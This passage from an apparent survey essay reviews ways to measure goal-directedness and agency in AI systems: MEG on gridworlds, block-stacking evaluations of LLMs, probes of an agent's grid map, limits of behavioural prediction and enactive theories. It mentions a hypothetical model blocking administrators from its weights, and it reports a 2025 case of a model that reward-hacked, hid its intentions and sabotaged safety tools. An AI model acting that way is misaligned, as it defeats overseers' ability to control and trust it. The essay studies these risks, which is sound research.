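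MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a small grid where the aim is to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal area and scored the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal went down, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched over many possible goals, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal covering just those squares predicted its behaviour better. The goal with the highest score is not always the one the system was optimised for.

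Evaluators also have to choose what to measure. Given enough candidate goals, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, much as McGregor and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Finding that a language model is highly goal-directed towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. Conversely, leaving out the variable that the system is trying to affect can make the score misleadingly low.

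### Missing cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They test MEG on variations of the mouse example, including one with no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese as well as possible. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

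Without cheese, the calculation gives every mouse a score of zero, even one that always turns left. The mouse gets −1 whatever it does, so there is only one level of success. The most random way to reach that level is to choose directions by tossing a coin, so the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this in a footnote, replying that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are *equally* goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but a test that gives every behaviour zero isn't permissive. The example does show that MEG can miss a goal, since a hungry mouse may want cheese very much and still score zero while it searches an empty grid. MacDermott and colleagues accept this point. They treat the score as evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter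 who suspects that the mouse wants cheese can test this by putting some in the grid.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed here depends on how we set up the model, because its choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But if every choice yields the same utility, the most random policy is again a coin toss and the score is again zero. We could get a positive score by giving different utilities to falling in sooner and falling in later, but for a different goal.

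Their objection about how finely we describe goals is stronger. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the two-sided grid, these goals give the same utility to the same outcomes, so they all score 0.69. New tests, such as offering bread on one side, can separate some of them, but someone can always describe a more specific goal that fits just as well.

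This refutes any claim that a high score identifies *the* goal of a system, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that MEG measures how well a given goal predicts behaviour. Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the case. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that blocks administrators from accessing its weights. It might be following a security rule too strictly or resisting any outside control. Evaluators would need to distinguish between these explanations, but they could ignore many other distinctions.

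Their last variation adds a second mouse that competes for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator could simplify the problem by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment. The score would then hold only while the second mouse kept that policy, which is a serious restriction for AI systems that respond to each other.

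Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits an observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues, who developed MEG, accept much of this. Their earlier essay describes agency as relative to the variables in a model. If a model includes only Mr Jones's choice to turn on his sprinkler, he has no agency in that model once the sprinkler breaks, even though he can still walk around his garden. But a relative measure need not be subjective, because two observers who choose the same variables, environment and candidate goal will calculate the same score.

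### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time might be easily distracted, or it might have poor eyesight. MEG would be 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two, so they compared a model's performance with the best it could do given its abilities:

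goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model can measure blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm. If it builds a tower of 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A model that is worse at measuring might build a tower of only 16 cm and still score 1, if that was the best it could do.

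The team tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two |
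| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work out the division and then build the towers, despite random errors and distractions |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

In the last two tasks, each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and the program sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

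To estimate what a model *could* do, the team gave it each part of a task separately. For example, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the builder's towers was the best performance they could expect from the model.

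Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failure was to stop measuring too soon. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

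The scores differed from ordinary task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable feature of each model.

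The team also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

These results depend on the assumption that short tasks reveal a model's full ability. If a model also makes too little effort on those tasks, the team will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. The score covers only the goal in the instructions, so a low score can't distinguish weak pursuit of that goal from strong pursuit of a different one. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing brevity very effectively.

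All eight models are now old, so their scores don't necessarily describe current systems. The team also tried some models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic evaluation difficult.

### Looking for goals inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a model that does reason before each move. They used GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that Okcu and colleagues used to study the gap between belief and action. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid drawn in text, with the whole grid in view.

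The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, which were seven squares wide, and 79 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Walls also made the task harder. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

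The team then put a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were steps towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs.

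Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always override this association. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs with a useless key and no door, so an overall score would have hidden its attraction to keys. The team found it by checking what the mistakes had in common.

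They also wanted to know whether mistakes came from a lack of purpose or from a wrong idea of the grid. To find out, they trained probes like those of Okcu and colleagues to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and located the model and the goal only roughly, on average within two squares.

The result is a rough map of the grid as the model represents it. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal according to this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58 per cent were correct according to the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures to pursue the goal happened because the model had inaccurate information about the grid.

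That conclusion may be too generous. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on a wrong map by chance. The map explained the largest share of mistakes in grids with few walls, where such coincidences are most likely. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

A second kind of probe was designed to read the model's plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent before. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model's map of the grid also became harder to read after reasoning, which may mean that the model had shifted from representing the whole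 grid to choosing its next move.

Probes can show that a model's internal activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the team recorded the model's internal activity on a grid where they had moved the goal or the model, then inserted that activity while the model worked on the original grid. This changed the model's choices only if they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble controlling the model's moves by editing its internal activity. So far, researchers can read something like a belief about the grid more easily than they can show that it drives the model's behaviour. A map that includes the goal square is still a belief about where the goal is, not a desire to reach it.

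Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes will ever find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, so the goal has no common signature.

Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is only weak evidence against the approach of Arghal and colleagues, who read a single model's activity while it works and don't need a signature that all models share. But it is a reason to expect that a probe trained on one model won't work on another. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, and then no probe would find "cheese" in its brain.

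### How much behaviour can reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a perfect record of what a system does may not reveal what it will do in a new setting. This is true even under assumptions that make prediction easier. They assume that the system has a model of the world, always chooses what it expects to be best, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where we observe it. They also assume that we know its utility function.

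Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible recover. In the data, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40 per cent of patients in the data had. Which treatment will the AI choose?

We know how patients respond at that blood pressure only for the 40 per cent who already had it. With treatment A, half of them recovered, which is 20 per cent of all patients. We don't know how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure, so A's success rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if none of them would recover, to 80 per cent, if all of them would. With treatment B, everyone who already had that blood pressure recovered, so its success rate is between 40 and 100 per cent.

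B might therefore be as much as 80 percentage points better than A, or as much as 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both fit the data perfectly and lead to opposite choices:

| Recovery rate | Treatment A | Treatment B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients (both world models) | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
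| With the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

We can't tell from the AI's behaviour which of these models it has, so we can't predict its choice. This is a precise version of Shah's worry that a description may fail in a new situation even if it has predicted the system well so far.

The theorems also show when we can predict the system's choices. If most of the original patients already had the new blood pressure, little would be unknown, and we might be able to rule out one of the treatments the system could choose. Observing the system in several environments narrows the possible choices further. But if we know only that something about the patients will change, but not what or how, no amount of data from the original setting lets us rule out any choice.

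Not knowing the system's goal makes its choices in the new setting even harder to infer. The AI may have developed its own idea of a healthy patient, which differs from the test result that doctors use. We can't infer anything about its choices unless we assume something about how the two are related. For example, if we assume that the AI's idea agrees with a healthy test result at least 90 per cent of the time, B could be at most 64 points worse than A by the AI's own standard, instead of 100.

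Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the original setting. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person affected would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can never tell from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair in this sense, because any behaviour is compatible with the belief that they are.

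### Combining behavioural tests with inspection

An evaluator can test a system's behaviour and also look inside it. She could first check whether the travel-booking model can read a timetable and compare fares when that is its only task, so that she doesn't mistake a lack of ability for a different goal. She could then change how the world works, for example by making some confirmed tickets worthless unless the traveller checks in the night before, and tell the model. If its goal is a timely arrival, its choices should adapt. She can calculate MEG for each candidate goal in each version of the test.

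If the model still sometimes buys a ticket for the evening flight, a probe for the arrival time it represented during the purchase could suggest whether it misread the timetable or has some other goal. To confirm either explanation, a researcher would have to change the represented time and see whether the purchase changed too. Arghal and colleagues had the most trouble with this step.

MacDermott and colleagues plan to bring the two kinds of evidence closer together by calculating MEG for utility functions that take a network's internal states as input. The candidate goals could then include things the network represents but no evaluator thought to list. Bellot and colleagues likewise see their theorems as a reason to find out what world model a system has, or to design systems whose world models people can inspect.

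Rajcic and Søgaard recommend focusing on realistic simulations with many interacting agents. Researchers could then study features such as persistence without first deciding what goal each system has. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that how people use AI keeps changing, so a simulation may soon stop matching real use. The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved also apply, because simulations let researchers observe more behaviour in more settings but can't cover every setting the system will encounter.

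Everitt and colleagues care about these measures because only a strongly goal-directed system will use unsafe means to reach a long-term goal. A measure could help developers monitor this property and perhaps build systems that pursue their goals only up to a point. But developers could also use it to train systems to be more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefits outweigh it, partly because developers already have many reasons and ways to train for goal-directedness without a measure. MacDermott and colleagues judge that their measure adds little risk, since bad actors can already train a system to pursue harmful goals.

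## Agency as self-maintenance in the enactive account

MEG can score a system on any goal an observer writes down. Enactive philosophers think this leaves out whether the goal matters to the system. In their view, a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar.

### How a bacterium maintains itself

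A bacterium absorbs sugar through its membrane and uses it to build proteins, fats and other large molecules. Some of these proteins are enzymes, which drive the reactions that build more molecules, including more enzymes. Others sit in the membrane and control what enters and leaves, which keeps the chemistry inside stable enough for new proteins to fold into working shapes. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps remaking its own parts, including the boundary between itself and its surroundings.

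*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes the pattern behind autopoiesis as organisational closure. Enzymes and membranes constrain a cell's chemistry, channelling it in some directions and not others. In a system with organisational closure, each constraint depends on at least one other and helps produce at least one other. The cell still needs a constant supply of energy and materials, so it is not closed in the everyday sense. If the supply stops, the parts wear out and nothing replaces them. Enactive philosophers call this condition precariousness.

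*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) warns that people often confuse closure with feedback. A thermostat has feedback, because its reading controls the heater and the heater changes the reading. But this loop does not build or repair the thermostat, whereas a bacterium's reactions build the bacterium.

Because the bacterium is precarious, some things are good or bad for it. Sucrose would exist without bacteria, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it (Segundo-Ortin, 2020, *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*). Enactive philosophers call dealing with the world in terms of what helps or harms "sense-making."

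Self-production alone doesn't explain why the bacterium swims. It may be in no danger where it is, and if survival were the only standard, a weak sugar solution that kept it alive would be as good as a strong one. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity as a requirement. An adaptive system registers whether it is moving toward or away from the limits of its survival, and adjusts before it reaches them. The bacterium does this by changing the rotation of its flagella, the whip-like tails that propel it. It registers only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, and has no access to its own position.

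### The three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition. They propose three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

*Individuality* means that the system defines its own identity and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium does this by making its own parts and the membrane around them, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

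*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system can modulate its coupling with the environment, at least some of the time. The coupling is the two-way exchange in which each affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two simpler versions and rejected both. One was that an agent supplies the energy for what happens, but a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. The other was to measure statistically which side influences the other. But a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way, except for a split second at the start. Their own version uses three equations:

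d*S*/d*t* = F<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = G<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = H<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for *S* and *E* have the same form, so we can't tell from them whether the agent or the environment is acting. The equation for *p* adds the asymmetry: during some period *T*, the agent changes some of the conditions in *Q*. The diver at the cliff edge goes from standing on solid ground to free fall with a few muscle movements, which would produce only a hop in the middle of a field.

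*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interactions by norms it generates, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they serve no norm of hers, so they aren't actions. When a cat pulls her kitten closer on a cold night, she meets the kitten's need for warmth, but the kitten isn't the agent because the cat did the regulating.

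These conditions describe what an agent is like without showing what could produce one. So Barandiaran and colleagues also describe a type of organisation that would satisfy all three. A system is an agent, for a particular coupling with its environment, if:

1. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down if isolated from the rest.
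2. It needs certain conditions that depend in turn on its environment, which consists of the outside processes that affect it and that it affects.
3. It changes the constraints on the coupling in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes.

This definition doesn't mention cells or chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a living thing is an agent if it has to regulate its interactions, but that an agent doesn't have to be alive. Habits might also form a self-maintaining network. Segundo-Ortin explains that a habit grows stronger each time you exercise it and weakens if you never do. A person's habits also support one another, and can become an identity that she acts to preserve. This helps enactive philosophers explain why people smoke, which would make no sense if they were concerned only with survival.

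### Flames, thermostats, robots and language models

The heat of a candle flame melts wax, turns it into vapour that burns, and draws in fresh air. Each process helps to sustain the others, and the flame goes out if one of them stops. In this respect, a flame resembles a bacterium more than any computer does. Jaeger groups flames with hurricanes as systems that organise themselves while using up a source of energy. Organisms also use some of that energy to build structures that direct the process. A flame doesn't make its wick, and it does nothing to find more wax when the supply runs low.

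A thermostat controls its surroundings but does little to maintain itself. It changes its exchange with the room by switching the heater on and off, so it has some interactional asymmetry. But a manufacturer decided which parts belong to it, and its user decides what temperature counts as right, so a thermostat that lets the room freeze has failed only by the user's standard.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery falls below 20 per cent is harder to classify. Its behaviour affects whether it keeps running, and Barandiaran and colleagues want models of agency to include feedback of this kind. But an engineer chose the 20 per cent threshold, and Barandiaran and colleagues regard a subsystem as an external constraint if it enforces a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. The robot also doesn't produce its own parts. It can sit for a month with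 a flat battery and work again once recharged, while a bacterium without energy falls apart.

The robot comes a little closer to qualifying as an agent under a shorter definition from the philosopher of biology Matteo Mossio, who attributes it to the theory of biological autonomy. Under this definition, a system is an agent if its own organisation enables its behaviour and that behaviour helps to maintain the organisation. Returning to the dock keeps the robot running but doesn't repair it.

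Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar language models and conclude that these models lack individuality. Engineers build and maintain the model, and it is hard to say whether the system consists of the text passing through the model, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

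Barandiaran and Almendros find no normativity in the models either. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a measure of error they chose, and the model faces no risk of falling apart if it does badly. They also note that models can often find their own mistakes when asked, but otherwise continue as if nothing were wrong. This evidence is now weak because, as they acknowledge, developers have built self-checking into newer reasoning models, though a model that corrects its mistakes without prompting still has nothing at stake in them.

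The model partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts it, and the model itself retains nothing of the exchange afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. Developers supply similar aids, such as stored memories, written plans and access to tools. The model can also partly shape what it responds to, because its output becomes part of its next input.

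| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Partly | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Partly | No |
| Self-charging robot | No | Yes | No |
| Language model | No | Partly | No |

Strictly, the other two conditions presuppose individuality, so the machines' scores for asymmetry assume a boundary that we have drawn for them. The verdicts also depend on how a system is organised rather than how well it performs, so a better language model would get the same result. Learning that a model isn't an agent in this sense tells us very little about what it will do.

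### How language models change human agency

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without having purposes of its own, but they don't conclude that language models are unimportant. ChatGPT resembles a library that talks. It learned from text that records what people wanted and how they tried to get it, so its output has the structure of purposeful speech. The person talking to it supplies the missing purposes, much as we can imagine an absent friend's half of a conversation.

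The model affects people most when it contributes while they are still working out what to do. Suppose a writer begins a sentence and the model, which has processed her earlier documents, offers an ending in her style. She accepts it because it seems to be what she meant. The model has helped to form her intention, which is more than storing her thought, as a notebook could, or carrying out her instructions, as a human assistant could. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency because it falls between an intention formed in the head and a task handed to a tool. The writer may experience the sentence as her own even though she didn't write all of it.

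They also worry about who controls these systems. Very few organisations can afford to train the largest models, and the ones that train them decide what the models learn from and which answers to reward. Automating work done in language removes workers who might have refused an order.

On this account, models have no agency of their own, which may be safer. A system that could create its own norms might adopt ours, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it could also revolt. They leave open whether some future digital system could become an agent.

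### Jaeger's case that machines only mimic agency

Jaeger is much more doubtful. He thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to arise in anything like today's computers, and would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He bases his argument on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

An organism's basic goal, staying alive, comes from its own organisation, whereas an algorithm works toward a target that someone else supplied, even one as general as finding patterns in a huge body of text.

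Organisms also don't separate software from hardware. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, and anyone can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works. In a cell, enzymes read the DNA, and the DNA contains the instructions for making those enzymes, so each depends on the other.

Finally, an algorithm operates in what Jaeger calls a "small world", where people have already put everything into a defined format. Organisms live in a "large world" of scarce and misleading information, and must work out what is relevant before they can solve any problem. For example, even bacteria have evolved ways to tell food from poison.

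The outside origin of a machine's goals is not enough to show that the machine isn't an agent. A person who learned honesty from her parents still has honesty as a goal, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that individuals can take on norms from society. They require that the individual acts by these norms and that success or failure has some effect on it. The better objection to machine agency is that failure has no effect on the machine.

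Jaeger also draws conclusions about what algorithms can do, but these have not held up well. In 2023 he listed common sense and coping with ambiguity among the abilities that algorithms could not acquire. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, an essay by an author sympathetic to the enactive approach, now treats common-sense knowledge as a problem that language models have overcome in practice. It turns out that a system can be competent, at least to this extent, without having anything at stake.

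Jaeger grants that a program can simulate self-production, but argues that the simulation would be incomplete and would still run on hardware it didn't make. Rubin and colleagues also accept that computers can model many aspects of life, but deny that any step-by-step procedure fully captures how living things produce the conditions for their own existence. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata* describes a project that makes it harder to separate simulated from real self-production. The researchers start with a grid like the Game of Life, specify no agent or body, and search for patterns that form by themselves, move around and withstand disturbances. Nobody would have designed such a pattern's boundary, and the pattern could break up. Whether it would be an agent or a simulation of one depends on whether the risk of breaking up inside a computer program counts as a real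 threat.

### The argument that agency depends on a reference frame

A group of reinforcement learning researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, accept roughly the same conditions as the enactive philosophers but reach a very different conclusion. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They split normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which gives four conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

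1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
2. Most systems have several plausible boundaries. We could count a stick as part of the person who is using it or as part of her environment. With a neural network, we could include all of its layers or only the last few, and important quantities, such as the best available policy, can depend on the choice.
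3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.
4. As with Dennett's lectern, every system's outputs fit some goal, so we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A program that follows a fixed rule adapts if we count any change in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule.
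6. Agency is the combination of these conditions, so whether a system has it depends on our choices about all of them. Those choices make up the reference frame.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. Some premises cover only "nearly all" or "many" systems, and the one about the source of action is only that two reasonable choices lead to different answers in some cases. In other cases, every reasonable frame might give the same answer. In physics, a car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but all observers agree on whether two cars crashed. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, yet ask which principles for choosing one are defensible, and the choice isn't arbitrary if some of them are.

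Enactive philosophers have a more direct reply. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to produce its own boundary and goal, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have them. A bacterium, for example, makes its membrane whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Jaeger likewise holds that a cell creates its own frame of reference, because it builds the structures through which it interacts with the world.

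This reply works fairly well for boundaries. We can interrupt one process and see which others run down to find out which processes belong to the network. A stick stays intact after its owner drops it, so it isn't part of her, and two biologists who ran the test would probably agree. But they would still have to decide which processes to examine and how long to wait. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a beaver's dam, which protects the beaver and depends on its constant repairs. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of it.

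The regress argument may show that some individuals exist without anyone having marked them off, but not that we can identify them without making choices.

The enactive philosophers concede more about the other conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a change in the conditions of a coupling and what is just another variable. Norms can also conflict within one person. A smoker who lights a cigarette preserves a habit but harms her lungs, so whether she has succeeded depends on the level we are describing. Ideally, we could apply their definition "almost automatically" to a model with unlabelled variables to find the agent and its norms, but they accept that the definition isn't ready for this. McGann's *Situated Agency* (2014), which also starts from the three conditions, raises the possibility that agency is only something observers ascribe.

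The enactive reply doesn't help find the boundary of a language model, because the model doesn't produce one. Someone has to decide whether "the system" means the trained network alone or the network with its prompt, memory and tools. An enactive philosopher sees this as a reason to deny that the system is an agent. Anyone who uses a looser definition should state the frame, as Abel and colleagues advise.

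### Disagreement over machines as sense-makers

Enactive philosophers long held that only a creature with something at stake could use language competently. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models now force them to accept either that these models are sense-makers despite having no living body, or that competence with language doesn't require sense-making.

The essay rejects the second option because it would undermine a central enactive claim, that human thinking is inseparable from lived experience. If a machine can do so much without experience, perhaps experience matters less to human thinking than enactive philosophers suppose. The essay instead recommends treating language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a technology-dependent form of embodiment. Enactive philosophers could then work out which features of sense-making are universal and which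 belong only to living things.

One version of the second option concedes less. Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that language models make up for the context they lack by using patterns derived from human language. Those patterns exist because people were making sense of their lives when they spoke and wrote. On this view, competence with language does require sense-making, but a model can rely on the sense-making of the people whose language it learned from. This explains what a model learns from text better than what it learns through trial and feedback.

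Other writers find more agency in current machines. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) calls today's AI agents "enactive machines" because they construct goals and interpretations as they operate. This seems to be the confusion Rubin and colleagues warn about, since a system can repeatedly revise its plans without producing itself. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) argues that language models have two forms of agency, because they can set events in motion and solve problems in pursuit of a goal, but that they lack the biological form.

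It might also be possible to build machines that meet the original standard. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) proposes AI made from networks of chemical reactions. Such a network would count as a minimal cognitive system once it could preserve its organisation by regulating its own activity in response to disturbances. Jaeger expects that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

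Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would rather bring enactive ideas into ordinary AI research (*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The four ideas they recommend are learning from continual experience, treating perception and action as inseparable, autonomy, and embodiment. In one of their examples, a system has learned from video that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the next colour, but that knowledge doesn't help it when the light breaks. A system that had learned by acting could experiment to find out what to do.

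Rafiee and Sutton assess autonomy by asking whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it does so by its own standards. They think language models fail both tests, because they learn by imitating human text and need outside signals to judge their answers. The first criticism is too strict, since Barandiaran and Almendros report that asking a model to review and correct its work can improve the results dramatically. But the standards still come from the people who wrote the training text and the instructions.

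Reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactive picture, because the system gathers its own data and learns from the results of its actions. Rafiee and Sutton see a "resonance" between the two rather than an equivalence, since important elements of the enactive picture are missing or weak in reinforcement learning. In particular, a designer usually decides what earns a reward. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside.

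Closing that gap would mean building a system with its own standards, the kind that Barandiaran and Almendros fear could revolt. But the four ideas don't have to be adopted together. An engineer could let a system learn from continual experience and give it a body to explore with, while still deciding herself what counts as success.

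## Can a system without goals of its own be dangerous?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues roughly that language models have no reason to turn against anyone because they have nothing at stake. Like the enactive philosophers, he starts from the idea of self-production, and he infers that we can dismiss the fear of language models trying to dominate or eliminate humanity. He still thinks models can do harm, but expects it to come from the tasks people give them and from models telling people what they want to hear.

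### From self-production to a lack of ambition

Heylighen's case can be set out in six steps:

1. Living things have values because they must keep producing themselves.
2. Natural selection turned this need into drives. Organisms competed for resources, so they evolved drives to survive, to acquire resources and, in many social species, to dominate others.
3. Language models don't produce themselves, and nobody selects them for survival. Developers and users select them for usefulness.
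4. So language models have no drive to survive or dominate.
5. So they have no motive to control or exterminate people.
6. The remaining task is to make sure that models apply the human values they have learned while they pursue their users' goals.

To explain how organisms got their values, Heylighen borrows the idea of a "vicarious selector" from Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution. A vicarious selector is an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that spits out anything bitter rejects the berry before it is poisoned. Humans have a vast number of these mechanisms, from pain to a sense of fairness, and Heylighen thinks no single formula could combine them.

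A language model has no mechanisms for maintaining itself. If its data centre lost power, the model would stop, and staff would have to restore the supply. Like Jaeger, Heylighen stresses that a model's goals come from someone else, and he calls such systems "allotelic". A model can set itself smaller goals, but only to carry out what its user asked for.

Heylighen expects selection for usefulness to make models submissive, and even sycophantic. Sycophancy is itself dangerous because it may encourage users' unhealthy beliefs. He attributes cases of paranoia, psychosis and suicide to conversations in which chatbots did this.

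However, developers can't select for usefulness directly. They select for something they can measure, such as a user's approval or a passed test, and a system may learn to score well on that measure without being useful. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Heylighen himself discusses it. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic found in 2025 that an experimental model trained on real coding environments had begun to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools. Nobody had trained or told it to do either, and Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking. Training meant to make a model useful can therefore make it much less submissive than step 3 suggests.

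### Motives that come with a task

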